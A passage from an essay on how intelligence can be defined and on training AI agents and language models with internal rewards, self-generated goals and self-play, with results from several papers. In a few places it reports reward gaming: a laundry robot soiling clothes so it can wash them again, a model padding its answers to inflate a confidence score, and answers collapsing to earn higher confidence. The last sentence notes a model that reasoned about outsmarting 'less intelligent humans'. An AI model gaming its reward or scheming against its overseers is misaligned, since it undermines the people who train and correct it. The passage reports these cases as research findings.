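The slow learner's experience can exceed 1 because Chollet counts the same material again each time a learner fails to absorb it. Another 90 games would not lower the fast learner's score, because it would learn nothing new from them. Chollet's measure ranks the built-in program last. Legg and Hutter's would rank it first, because the program wins from the first game and their measure ignores how an agent acquired its abilities.

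Chollet's definition does not mention reward, but it still depends on scoring. Every task has a scoring function, and someone has to choose the tasks, the level of skill that counts as success, and the value of each success. Chollet acknowledges this and calls the values the "subjective frame of reference" of his definition. He would give high values to tasks that matter to humans and none to tasks that don't. He sees no neutral alternative, because human intelligence is specialised. For example, people are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but when the goal is the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point.

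Chollet's definition separates the learner's score from the feedback it receives, whereas Legg and Hutter's measure uses one number for both. Chollet's scoring function produces a score and separate feedback, which may reveal all, part or none of the score. His definition therefore requires an evaluation criterion but not a reward. Chollet assumes that the learner aims to write good skill programs, and says he does not try to model why it has that aim.

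He also thinks that learning only from reward can leave a learner badly prepared. A ten-year-old who had learned only the simplest way to get the most candy by that age would not be well educated. Children often pursue games and apparently useless knowledge out of curiosity, and these prepare them for situations that their past rewards did not cover.

Chollet treats a training algorithm as the intelligent system and the trained network as a skill program, which on his account is not intelligent. A collection of finished narrow skills, however large, would then not count as intelligence. Language models don't fit this division well, because a model with fixed weights can still pick up a new task from a prompt, while Chollet's skill programs adapt only within one task.

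*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that tests built on Chollet's idea may measure aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle. That is a problem with the tests more than with the definition, which allows any tasks. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on these puzzles, reports that systems with similar accuracy differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency, and takes this as support for Chollet. But it compares cost, while his formula counts only information, though he mentions that computation, time and energy might be added.

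### Adapting with too little knowledge and time

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, also distinguishes intelligence from skill. A program can sort a list perfectly, yet few people would call it intelligent. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang defines intelligence as a system's ability to adapt to its surroundings when it has too little knowledge, time and computing power for the problems it faces.

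Wang specifies three conditions. The system is finite, so it has to manage its limited memory and computing power. It works in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment and an answer can come too late to be useful. And it is open, which means that nobody restricts the content of what it may be told or asked. Such a system can only do its best with what it has, without a ready-made procedure for each kind of problem or any guarantee that its answers are correct or the best possible. For Wang, the opposite of intelligence is an ability that never changes, like an instinct or a fixed algorithm. He adds that instinct often works better in a stable environment.

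AIXI, the theoretical agent at the top of Legg and Hutter's scale, would therefore be a poor example of intelligence. It uses unlimited computing power to consider every possibility and pick the best. Wang doubts that people normally regard this as an intelligent way to solve a problem. Legg and Hutter think it is a mistake to include resource limits in the definition, so the two sides disagree about what "intelligence" means.

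Wang's most unusual claim is that adaptation refers to the attempt, not the result. A system adapts if it adjusts its behaviour based on past experience, even if the future turns out differently and the adjustment makes matters worse. This seems to remove the outside criterion, since nobody needs to score the outcome.

However, judging an attempt still requires a standard. Suppose a baker notices that she sells fewer loaves on rainy Saturdays, so she bakes fewer when rain is forecast. One wet Saturday a festival comes to town and she runs out. Her adjustment was still reasonable given what she knew, but only because she wants to sell her bread without wasting any. If she wanted as many stale loaves as possible to feed her pigs, the same adjustment would have been a mistake. Wang judges an attempt by whether it is reasonable instead of whether it succeeds, and takes the goal from the system's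 own tasks instead of from an examiner.

Wang reintroduces an examiner when comparing systems. In *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2022) writes S(t) for a system's problem-solving ability at time t and defines intelligence as S′(t), the rate at which that ability changes. Suppose two programs each solve 80 out of 100 problems today, but a month ago one solved 80 and the other 20. They are equally skilled now, but only the one that improved has shown that it can learn. Wang notes that the original IQ was also a ratio of this sort, a child's "mental age" divided by actual age.

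But calculating the rate requires the scores. Wang accepts that every practical test has to use concrete problems and that the choice of problems will bias the result, so he concludes that no single test can settle how intelligent a system is. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to his earlier paper, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role in the definition, because that is closer to how people speak of intelligent animals and human experts.

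### Predicting and benefiting

Rudolf Carnap, in his work on "probability", proposed four criteria for choosing between definitions of a vague word. A good definition is reasonably close to ordinary usage, exact, fruitful for science, and simple. Closeness to usage can give way to the other criteria. Zoologists, for example, stopped counting whales as fish because the narrower concept was more useful to them. Wang had already applied these criteria to intelligence when Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, used them to judge six definitions: IQ scores, complex problem solving, maximising reward, adaptation, learning efficiency, and prediction.

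Chen's objections to external reward start from the experiment in which children could eat a marshmallow now or wait and receive more. Judging agents by what they gain at each moment makes the child who eats immediately look cleverer. Judging them by what they have at the end makes a child who got more marshmallows by luck look as clever as one who planned it. A child who dislikes marshmallows will do badly on both measures.

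Only the point about dislike affects Legg and Hutter's measure. The measure uses an agent's expected total reward across many environments, so an agent cannot score high by grabbing small rewards or relying on luck.

Internal rewards have other problems. Chen imagines a laundry robot that is rewarded for cleaning dirty clothes and starts to soil clean ones so that it can wash them again. He thinks this conflicts with our idea of intelligence. It seems to make the robot bad at its job rather than unintelligent, since a robot that discovers such a scheme may be quite clever. His practical objection is stronger. Nobody can measure how much internal reward a person gets, so we cannot use it to compare humans with machines.

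Chen is less fair to the definitions by learning and adaptation. He says that the learning definition assumes unlimited data, although Chollet's formula gives a learner a lower score the more data it uses. He says that the adaptation definition would make viruses intelligent because some can infect several species. But Wang counts only changes that a single system makes during its lifetime as a result of its own experience, which excludes adaptation by natural selection.

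Chen likes prediction best of the six but finds it incomplete. A weather forecasting system predicts well, but most people would not call it intelligent. If two people foresee rain and only one takes an umbrella, they are still equally intelligent under a definition based on prediction alone. He proposes defining intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". For example, suppose two people correctly expect a good olive harvest. One uses less oil for now because it will soon be cheaper, while the other reserves olive presses and makes a fortune renting them out. Chen considers the second more intelligent because she gained more from the same forecast.

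"Benefit" adds two things to prediction. The first is a causal condition that the gain must come from the prediction, so someone who rented the presses by mistake and then got rich would not count. This condition improves on definitions based only on results, although it is hard to check from outside. The second is a scale of better and worse outcomes. Chen divides the ability to benefit into thinking of possible actions and assigning values to the resulting states, as a reward function does.

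Chen says the values belong to the agent. Someone who ruins her health to give her family a better life may be acting intelligently if she values their welfare more than her own health. But Chen admits that observers disagree about benefits. When an animal licks its wound, an observer who believes that licking helps wounds heal will consider it intelligent, and one who believes that licking causes infection will not. He accepts this subjectivity as part of the ordinary concept.

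So this approach still depends on reward, under another name, and reward is still difficult to measure in humans. To solve this, Chen proposes testing people and machines in small simulated worlds where the tester can control their information and align their goals. In practice, the tester still sets the goal, as in the tests Chen criticised, and someone who finds the simulated world boring will still get a low score.

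*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) defines intelligence as a capacity to acquire and use internal structure that improves prediction, control and robustness with limited energy, time and memory. The structure has to be useful, for example by helping the system choose better actions or recover from a disturbance, so complexity alone is not enough. The definition therefore depends on what counts as useful, which varies with the task. A detailed memory of every face in a crowd, for instance, is useful to a detective but not to a street sweeper.

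### Lists of human abilities

Another approach is to list what people can do and check whether a machine can do it too. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes its list from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from human test results. The theory puts a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory beneath it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. A machine gets an "AGI Score" from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI.

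Ten broad abilities count for 10% of the score each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and processing speed. The machine receives no reward during the test, but the examiners need an answer key for every question, a standard for the well-educated adult, and a weight for each ability.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, criticises weighting the abilities equally. A system that scores 90% for speed and zero for storing long-term memories earns nine points from the two together, although it is doubtful that a system which retains nothing new is generally intelligent. Reynolds wrote that many models had this weakness and relied on very long prompts or external files to compensate. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes that general intelligence means being good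 enough at all the abilities, and compares systems under several ways of combining the scores.

The ranking of two systems can depend on how far the observer thinks strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. If one system scores 90% on nine abilities and 0% on the tenth, and another scores 80% on all ten, the first has the higher simple average, 81% to 80%. If the observer instead multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, the first system gets 0% and the second still gets 80%.

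Under a definition of this type, a sufficiently complete collection of skills counts as general intelligence, whether one mechanism produces all ten abilities or ten separate programs do. The amount of training that went into them doesn't matter either, though Chollet would object to this. As with IQ tests, a high score suggests wider ability in a person, but a machine whose developers prepared it for the ten abilities may have no others. The item for long-term memory storage requires the machine to retain something new, but retaining a fact is much easier than learning a trade.

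*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also notes that neither the ability lists nor Chollet's definition specifies whether an intelligent system need only do well at tasks that someone else assigns or must also set goals for itself.

### Does every definition imply a score?

Each definition so far has moved the outside criterion, and there is a short argument that no definition can remove it. A measure of intelligence ranks agents, which requires a standard of better and worse, and such a standard can be written as a score. Every measure of intelligence therefore contains a score, and some people would conclude that intelligence makes no sense without a reward function.

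A measure of intelligence ranks agents almost by definition, but a definition of intelligence need not be a measure. Intelligence could be defined as something a system either has or lacks. Few of the authors here would be satisfied with that. Chollet calls general intelligence a spectrum, and Wang also regards intelligence as a matter of degree.

The need for a standard of better and worse is less obvious. One can rank people by height without thinking that taller is better. Wang describes a school of research that tries to reproduce the structure of the brain. Its members could rank machines by how closely they resemble a brain, without asking whether the machines succeed at anything. Wang rejects such a definition because it rules out other forms of intelligence, just as requiring feathers for flight would rule out aeroplanes. But if intelligence is a kind of competence, something has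 to count as doing well. Legg and Hutter found that definitions commonly connect intelligence with an ability to succeed or "profit".

The claim about scores is mathematical. If there are finitely many agents and any two can be compared, each can be scored by the number of agents ranked below it. Scores can also be assigned to infinitely many agents if each is a computer program, because one can list all programs and score them one by one, always leaving room for the next.

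Perhaps not every pair of agents can be compared. Chen's definition has two parts, accuracy of prediction and ability to benefit, and does not specify their relative weights. Suppose agent X scores 8 for prediction and 3 for benefit, and agent Y scores 3 and 8. Each is better in one respect, and the definition ranks neither above the other. They are not tied either, because then any improvement in X would put it ahead of Y. If X's benefit score rises from 3 to 4, X is better than it was, but the definition still ranks neither agent above the other.

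Mathematicians call a ranking with such gaps a partial order. No single number can represent it exactly, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Learning can produce gaps too. Chen describes a student who learns quickly at first and slows down after mastering 90% of the material, and another who starts slowly but is faster from that point on. Neither is the more efficient learner unless someone decides which stage matters more.

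Wang expects intelligence to give only a partial order even among versions of his own reasoning program, because some will do better in one environment and some in another. He suggests that a system more intelligent than p per cent of the systems it is compared with could be given an "IQ" of p. That number would change with the pool of systems.

The argument therefore needs to be corrected to say that a partial order, meaning a standard that leaves some pairs unranked, requires several scores instead of one, such as one for prediction and one for benefit. This is a concession, because people who want one number for intelligence have to add a judgement that the standard does not supply. But each score is still an evaluation criterion, so partial orders do not remove the need for criteria.

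The step from a score to a reward function is a much bigger problem. The scores in the argument rate agents, whereas a reward function rates what an agent does, step by step or by its outcomes. Suppose a program contains a complete strategy for the card game but exactly imitates the fast learner's play at every stage. Any reward based only on play would be the same for both, but Chollet's measure gives the program a far lower score because its priors are so large. His ranking of agents can therefore be written as a score but not as a reward for behaviour.

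### Goals inferred from behaviour

An observer might avoid choosing a standard by working out what an agent is already trying to do. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposes a way to do this, based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between two kinds of explanation. We explain a planet's orbit mechanically, but usually explain an animal's movements by what it wants and believes. The paper describes a system either as a "device", by a rule from inputs to outputs, or as an "agent", by the function it optimises. It then uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, to calculate the probability of each description from the system's behaviour alone. The paper illustrates the method with the movements of an object on a small grid.

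In a simplified example, an object on a grid of 100 squares moves six squares to the right in a straight line. If it is a device that picks one of four directions at random at each step, the probability of those moves is 1 in 4<sup>6</sup>, or 1 in 4,096. If it is an agent that takes the shortest route to its goal, and every square is equally likely to be that goal, the probability is at least 1 in 100. An observer who considered the two descriptions equally likely beforehand should now be about 98% confident that the object is an agent.

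The result depends on which descriptions the observer considers. Describing the object as a device that always moves right explains its path even better than describing it as an agent. To rule that out, the observer would have to start the object on the far side of the square and see whether it turned back. The observer also needs a prior opinion about which devices and goals are plausible, because every behaviour optimises *something*; even a stone perfectly achieves the goal of staying where it is. Orseau and colleagues therefore speak of a "subjective probability" and describe the definition of agency as relative in their title. Similarly, mkschleg, in *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, summarises a paper by Sutton in which having a goal depends partly on the stance an observer takes. A thermostat's owner, for instance, sees it as trying to maintain a temperature.

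Inferring goals would solve the problem of the mathematician who looks stupid because she ignores the tester's rewards. An observer could notice what she was doing and judge her by that instead.

It still would not show how intelligent the mathematician is. She and the stone both achieve their goals, so an observer also has to consider how hard those goals are. One way to measure difficulty could be to estimate what share of all possible policies would do as well. Almost any policy keeps a stone in place, but very few prove a theorem. Although the observer no longer chooses the goal, they still have to choose a rule for counting policies, and a different rule could change the ranking.

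### The observer's criterion and the agent's needs

Every definition here needs a criterion if it is to compare agents, but only the people making the comparison need to know it. An examiner can't mark a history paper without some idea of a good answer, but a candidate can write a brilliant paper without seeing the marking scheme. Marks on her earlier essays may have helped her become good at history, but she did not need them. In the same way, Hendrycks and colleagues can score a machine that never learns its score, and an observer can infer an agent's goal without communicating with it.

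AIXI needs a reward in every environment only because Hutter designed it that way. Even if intelligence cannot be defined without a score, it does not follow that an intelligent system must receive one.

In a test, a reward can show the agent what the examiner wants, but one sentence or two worked examples may do so just as well. Outside a test, the agent needs a reason to do one thing rather than another. Chollet takes this reason for granted in his formula by assuming that the learner aims at skill. These definitions don't require the reason to be a number or to come from someone else.

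## Agents whose rewards come from inside

An internal drive could give an agent a reason to act, and if the drive worked in every environment, nobody would have to score the agent's work. Four drives have received most of the attention: gaining knowledge, seeking out what the agent can't predict, keeping its options open, and avoiding surprise.

### Knowledge and curiosity

Laurent Orseau started from AIXI, the theoretical agent that assigns a probability to every computable environment, and took away its reward. His knowledge-seeking agent chooses the actions that it expects to change those probabilities most. If w(μ) is the probability of environment μ before an observation and w′(μ) the probability afterwards, the observation is worth

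$$\sum_{\mu} w'(\mu)\,\log_2\frac{w'(\mu)}{w(\mu)}$$

bits of information. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads. Tails proves that it is fair, which is worth 1 bit. Heads only makes two heads more likely and is worth about 0.08 bits. Tails comes up a quarter of the time, so the agent expects about 0.31 bits from a toss.

Orseau's earliest agents looked for observations they considered improbable. This works in a world without chance, because every unexpected observation rules out some hypothesis about the world. But each outcome of a fair coin toss has a probability of one half, however many tosses the agent has seen, so such an agent might toss the coin forever. With the formula above, tosses have no value once the agent knows that the coin is fair.

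A knowledge seeker also avoids a problem that worried Legg and Hutter, in which an agent sets its own reward to the maximum. Orseau and Mark Ring imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent overwrite what it observes. A reward maximiser would use the box to show itself high rewards, but a knowledge seeker would learn nothing from data it had written itself. Like AIXI, though, a knowledge seeker is impossible to build. It also values all information equally, so it would map the pebbles on a beach rather than find the cause of a disease if the pebbles provided more information.

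Real programs can't consider every possible environment. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a cheaper version around 1990, in which the agent predicts its next observation and its reward is the size of the error:

$$r_t = \lVert \hat{s}_{t+1} - s_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

An agent rewarded for its own prediction errors goes where its predictions are poor, learns to predict better, and moves on as the reward shrinks. The standard failure occurs when the agent finds a television showing static. Static is unpredictable, so the error never falls and the agent keeps watching.

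Schmidhuber's remedy was to reward the improvement in prediction instead of the error. If the agent's error stays at 10 for the static but falls from 8 to 5 for an unfamiliar lock, the static earns 0 and the lock earns 3. But the agent has to keep returning to each activity to measure its progress, and may give up on anything that is slow to show results. Another remedy is to predict only the parts of the scene that the agent's actions affect, which removes the static. This fails if the agent holds a remote control that switches to a random channel, because its actions then change the picture unpredictably.

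### Options and surprises

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed *empowerment*, which measures how much influence an agent could have. It is the largest amount of information that the agent's next n actions can carry into the state of the world after those actions:

$$\mathcal{E}_n(s)=\max_{p(a_1,\ldots,a_n)} I(A_1,\ldots,A_n;\,S_{t+n}\mid s)$$

In a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. A robot in the middle of an open floor that takes two steps, each in one of four directions, can end up on nine squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. In a corner, where walls block some steps, it can reach six squares and has about 2.6 bits. In a locked cupboard, where it can't move, it has zero. Static doesn't add to the agent's empowerment, because no action affects it.

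An agent driven by empowerment avoids cupboards and collects keys, but it has no reason to use the keys. It may stand in the middle of the floor indefinitely to keep its options open. It also counts a wall of 20 light switches as 20 bits of empowerment, which is more than most useful tools provide. Defenders can reply that empowerment is a good drive for an agent that doesn't yet know what it will have to do, since options are useful for almost any goal. That seems right, but the agent still has to get its goal from somewhere else.

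The neuroscientist Karl Friston holds nearly the opposite of the curiosity view. According to his free-energy principle, living things act to keep their surprise low on average. The surprise of an observation o is −log p(o), where p is the creature's own model of what it will observe. Critics objected that a creature would then do best to sit in a dark, empty room, where nothing unexpected happens.

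Friston and his colleagues replied that surprise depends on the creature. A human's model includes regular meals, light and company, so a human in a dark room soon becomes hungry, which the model rates as very improbable. This reply saves the theory but makes it harder to distinguish from reward. Suppose the creature gives each observation a probability proportional to e<sup>r(o)</sup>, where r(o) is a reward. Then

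$$-\log p(o) = \log Z - r(o),$$

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Minimising surprise is now the same as maximising r. What the creature "expects" is what it wants, and evolution chose the expectations. Friston's other reply is that a creature which plans ahead will also try to reduce its uncertainty, for example by switching on the light to see what is in the room. This brings back something close to Orseau's information gain.

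Sutton draws a related distinction in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), a conversation with the psychologist Stephen Hanson. A thermostat works to reduce an error to zero and is given the action to take, whereas a reward maximiser has to work out what to do. Friston's hungry human has something of both, since her model specifies the state she should be in but not how to get food.

### Goals that the agent sets itself

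A drive can also lead an agent to invent tasks and practise them. The agent picks a goal from those it can represent, such as having the red block on the shelf, and its policy takes that goal as an input. After each attempt, the agent compares the result with the goal and gives itself a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If it drops the block into a box on the way to the shelf, it can store the attempt as a successful example of putting a block in a box. When choosing goals, it favours those at which it is improving or succeeds about half the time.

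How does it find goals of the right difficulty? In *asymmetric self-play*, one copy of the agent, usually called Alice, does something in the environment, and another copy, Bob, has to repeat or undo it. If Alice takes t<sub>A</sub> steps and Bob t<sub>B</sub>, then, up to a scaling factor, their rewards are

$$R_A=\max(0,\;t_B-t_A),\qquad R_B=-t_B.$$

Suppose Alice needs 5 steps to open a drawer and Bob needs 20 to close it. Alice's reward is the difference, 15. Once Bob can close it in 6, her reward falls to 1, so she has to find another task. She does best with tasks that are quick for her and slow for him, so Bob gets a series of problems just beyond his ability. A person wrote the two reward formulas, but nobody scores the individual tasks.

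The goals such an agent can set depend on how it represents them. An agent that describes the world by the positions of blocks will never try to whistle. Designers can widen the range by letting the agent state goals in language, but most of those goals will then be ones people have already thought of.

The case for open-ended learning of this kind is that nobody can list in advance everything worth learning. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Khurram Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab with Sutton, argues that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains other agents. However many tasks people prepare, he argues, there will be more to learn, so an agent that can learn anything has to learn from its own experience. Sutton and Javed call this the big world hypothesis.

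The argument against a fixed syllabus is a good one, but it doesn't settle which of the infinitely many remaining things an agent should learn. In 2024, Edward Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind defined an open-ended system as one whose products an observer keeps finding both new and learnable, which excludes random noise and repetition. But a system might meet this definition by inventing new card games forever, and whether that counts as progress depends on what the observer cares about.

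### Who chose the drive?

In animals, the brain computes the reward but evolution fixed the rule. Singh, Lewis and Barto, whose hungry and thirsty agents appeared earlier, express this as a search over reward functions:

$$r^{*}=\arg\max_{r}\;\mathbb{E}\,[\,F(\text{the life of an agent that learns from } r)\,]$$

F is fitness, and the average covers the environments in which the agent might be born. The agent learns during its life, while the search for r takes place across many lives. In another of their experiments, boxes contained food only during the second half of an agent's life. The best reward functions rewarded the agent for opening boxes from the beginning, when all of them were empty. An observer would have said the agent was playing. Opening empty boxes didn't raise its fitness at the time, but it had the urge to open them because that urge raised its fitness later.

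Curiosity and play can therefore have an outside origin, just as hunger does. An agent can't avoid this by choosing its own drives, because to prefer one drive to another it must already have some standard. A smoker may decide to get rid of her craving because she wants to see her grandchildren grow up. She may also have decided, for some further reason, to care more about her family, but her reasons eventually end in something she did not choose. No human being is independent if independence means choosing all one's drives.

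An agent can also be independent in weaker ways. It may be one that can revise some of its drives based on its other drives, as the smoker does. Its drives may be hard for others to change. In this sense a wolf is more independent than a trained dog, though not obviously more intelligent. Or its rewards may come from one rule, fixed in advance, that covers tasks nobody foresaw. Evolution did not add a new reward when people began to play chess or repair bicycles. A designer who gives a machine curiosity and then leaves it alone is in much the same position.

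Only this third kind matters for the objection that a system needs a reward for each task. A machine can have this kind even if an engineer chose its drive.

### Sutton's criticism of language models

Sutton insists that an agent must have a goal, but it need not choose that goal itself. He told Hanson in the AIhub conversation that a general computational ability to maximise reward is intelligence "almost by definition", and that it comes in degrees. He considers cats really intelligent, for example. When Hanson objected that this left out the internal models people use to understand the world, Sutton replied that "reward is enough" describes the problem, and that an agent may well need a model to solve it.

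In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, he argued that language models fail this requirement. They learn to imitate what people would say, and he did not accept predicting the next token as a real goal, because the prediction changes nothing in the world. An animal expects something to happen when it acts, sees what does happen and learns from the difference, but a model talking to a user doesn't find out whether it was right and so can't learn in this way.

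Patel objected that a model needs the knowledge it gets from imitation before it can make progress by learning from reward, and that models trained on mathematics problems do have a goal, which is to get the answer right. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, added that animals don't start from nothing either, since they are born with a great deal that they owe to evolution. He regards pretraining as a crude substitute for evolution.

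In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton takes some of this into account. He calls language models an amazing breakthrough that covers perhaps a quarter of intelligence, and says that prior knowledge and learning should work together. Javed doesn't object to any amount of pretraining. They complain that learning then stops, because the weights don't change while people use the model. Sonya Huang, one of the hosts, points out that models remember facts about their users and learn from the context. Javed accepts that context changes the model's state but doesn't think this is enough. He mentions people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and, over two or three years, learn to walk again by watching their feet.

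The hosts also mentioned Cursor, a programming tool whose developers update its models based on how people use it. Javed agreed that this was continual learning, but said that it works by pooling data from many users. Updating one person's copy on a single example damages what it has already learned. Sutton thinks this "catastrophic forgetting" can be fixed. He would give each weight its own learning rate, so that most weights barely change, and keep adding new random units to the network. Nobody has yet shown that this works for a large language model.

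Huang's best objection was that people learn from teachers and correct answers at school. She said squirrels can't prove theorems. Sutton answered that no animal learns by supervised learning, since nobody can tell another creature how to move its muscles. A teacher can tell a pupil that the capital of France is Paris, but the pupil has to discover how to pronounce it. This is true of pronunciation but has little bearing on theorems, where the hard part is the content and people get most of it from others. Javed conceded this when he said that an agent's experience should include our culture.

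Sutton's own position also contains a tension. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, a model with fixed weights is intelligent to the degree that it can achieve them, just as an expert with amnesia is. Continual learning becomes necessary only if the model keeps facing things it could not have learned beforehand. The big world hypothesis says that it will, but this is a claim about the world and not part of the definition. The hypothesis seems very plausible for a household robot and less so for a program that translates contracts.

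Sutton and Javed also think it is a mistake to rely on synthetic data, which are training examples generated by programs. Javed asked who would produce the data if all the engineers went on holiday. For a drone that navigates by echoes, as a bat does, experts would first have to work out what data it needed. Huang replied that self-driving car companies had trained successfully in simulation. Javed answered that engineers had to keep correcting the simulators, and that an agent should build and correct its own. Some experiments have now removed part of the need for engineers.

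### Training on a model's own confidence

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, kept the usual method of training on mathematics problems but threw away the answers. Their method, Intuitor, rewards a model for being confident. At each token the model gives every possible next token a probability, and its "self-certainty" measures how far these probabilities are from being equal:

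$$\text{self-certainty}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\,\|\,p_t)$$

T is the number of tokens in the answer, p<sub>t</sub> is the model's probabilities at token t, and U is a distribution in which all tokens are equally likely. If there were only two possible tokens, probabilities of 60% and 40% would score 0.02, while 90% and 10% would score 0.51. The model answers each problem seven times, and training makes the more confident answers more likely.

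They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 7,500 problems and compared it with a copy trained in the usual way on correct answers.

| Test | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 67.3% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 54.4% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval-O) | 23.6% | 34.1% | 41.6% |
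| Writing programs (LiveCodeBench) | 9.3% | 8.5% | 15.3% |

The copy rewarded for confidence did almost as well in mathematics as the copy rewarded for correct answers, and better in programming, which neither had practised. An even smaller model rewarded for confidence improved from 0.2% to 71.1% on school mathematics. It can hardly have learned arithmetic from questions without answers. Before this training it had responded to chat prompts with repetitive nonsense, so it probably knew the mathematics from pretraining and learned to use it in its answers.

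The reward could also be cheated. When a frozen copy of the original model measured the confidence, the model in training learned after about 100 updates to raise its score by adding a second, already solved problem to its answer, and its accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the measuring model changed along with the one in training, and Zhao, Kang and colleagues concluded that their method resisted such cheating.

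Later results are less encouraging. *No Free Lunch* (2025) found that internal feedback helped base models early in training but did little for models that developers had already trained to follow instructions. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, then explained why the gains run out. Their main example is majority voting, in which the model answers a question several times and the most common answer counts as correct. If p is the probability of the majority answer and β the strength of the penalty for drifting from the earlier model, training on that reward moves the probability towards

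$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+(1-p)}.$$

With β = 1, an answer's probability rises from 40% to 64%, then 83%, then 93% (a real training step covers only part of each increase). The formula does not take into account whether the answer is right. Training makes the model more likely to give the answers it already tended to give, which helps if those answers are mostly good.

In their experiments, training on majority votes at first worked as well as training on correct answers. Later, the model's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. Changing the settings delayed the collapse, but even the most stable run failed after about 1,000 steps. When they trained on 25 problems one at a time, the model's preferred answer changed between right and wrong in only three cases, and in the other 22 the model became more likely to give its initial answer.

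One of their results doesn't fit this simple picture. Training on 32 problems whose majority answers were nearly all wrong still improved scores on other problems, and training on sets of up to 128 problems did not cause a collapse. He and colleagues suggest that the model memorises a small set without otherwise changing much, and that it then gives its most common answer more often, which helps on problems where that answer is right.

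The pattern in programming is similar. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), two of whom had also worked on Intuitor, tested four confidence rewards on 6,753 programming problems. Training with the best one reached 16.6% on LiveCodeBench after 30 steps, slightly above the 15.4% reached after 100 steps of training on real test results. With Intuitor's reward, however, the score had fallen to 9.3% by step 200. Short answers earn higher confidence scores, so the models' answers shrank from about 7,300 tokens to 1,000 or fewer, and the reasoning disappeared. Jin and colleagues recommend finding rewards that can be verified from outside the model.

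### Models that write their own exercises

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the model also invents the problems. As in asymmetric self-play, one model has two roles, proposer and solver. The proposer writes a short program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program and records the output. The solver then has to predict the output from the program and input, find an input that makes the program produce a given output, or write a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs.

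The solver receives a reward of 1 for a correct solution. The proposer receives 1 minus the solver's success rate, or nothing if the solver always succeeds or always fails. If the solver solves a problem once in eight attempts, the proposer receives 0.875. The stated aim was to favour problems of moderate difficulty, but this formula gives the highest reward for problems the solver rarely solves.

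The process started from one program that returns its input unchanged. A 7-billion-parameter model already trained on code improved from 56.6% to 61.6% on programming tests and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics. It averaged 50.4% overall, 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model, which had practised on 57,000 problems from people. Larger models gained more, with improvements of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

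Learning to propose good problems added little in a test on a general 7-billion-parameter model. Full training raised the average score from 39.8% to 46.8%, and training without any reward for the proposer still raised it to 45.4%. Most of the gain therefore came from solving checked problems. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) raises the question of whether such training goes beyond what the base model could already do.

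Later systems have struggled to keep improving. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trained models to search for information without human examples, reports further gains in the second round of training, but also growing instability in the larger model. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes a failure in which new problems look different but require the same reasoning as before. This counts against the hope that a model left to itself will keep finding new things to learn. A survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), cites a study that found that collapse is the normal outcome unless something controls which data enter training and ties the reward to reality.

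### What still comes from outside

"Without external rewards" and "zero data" describe different training setups. Some methods use questions from people and have the model score the answers, while in others the model writes the questions and the scores come from outside it.

| Method | Source of the problems | Source of the marks |
|---|---|---|
| Intuitor | People | The model's confidence |
| Majority voting | People | Agreement among the model's answers |
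| R-Zero | The model | Agreement among the model's answers |
| Absolute Zero | The model | A Python interpreter |
| SPICE | The model, using documents | Reference answers the model takes from the documents |

*Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes several more methods, including one that uses labelled examples to guide the questions and train the solver. According to He and colleagues, Absolute Zero uses external rewards, because the code interpreter's result doesn't depend on the model's confidence in its answer. They expect such methods to improve models more than internal rewards do, since a program that checks proofs or runs code remains just as reliable when the model improves. They also trained models to check their own solutions to arithmetic puzzles, which worked much better than rewarding confidence, because checking that some numbers add up to a target is much easier than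 finding the numbers. They count this reward as external too, even though it came from the model itself.

In Absolute Zero, an interpreter marks each answer instead of a person, so the method partly meets Javed's challenge about the holiday. But people chose Python for the problems, excluded programs that might damage the computer, required each program to give the same output twice, and wrote both reward formulas. The model had also learned from a huge amount of human text and code before it proposed any problems. Zhao, Wu and colleagues add that people still need to supervise such training, since one of their models wrote in its reasoning about outsmarting "less intelligent humans".

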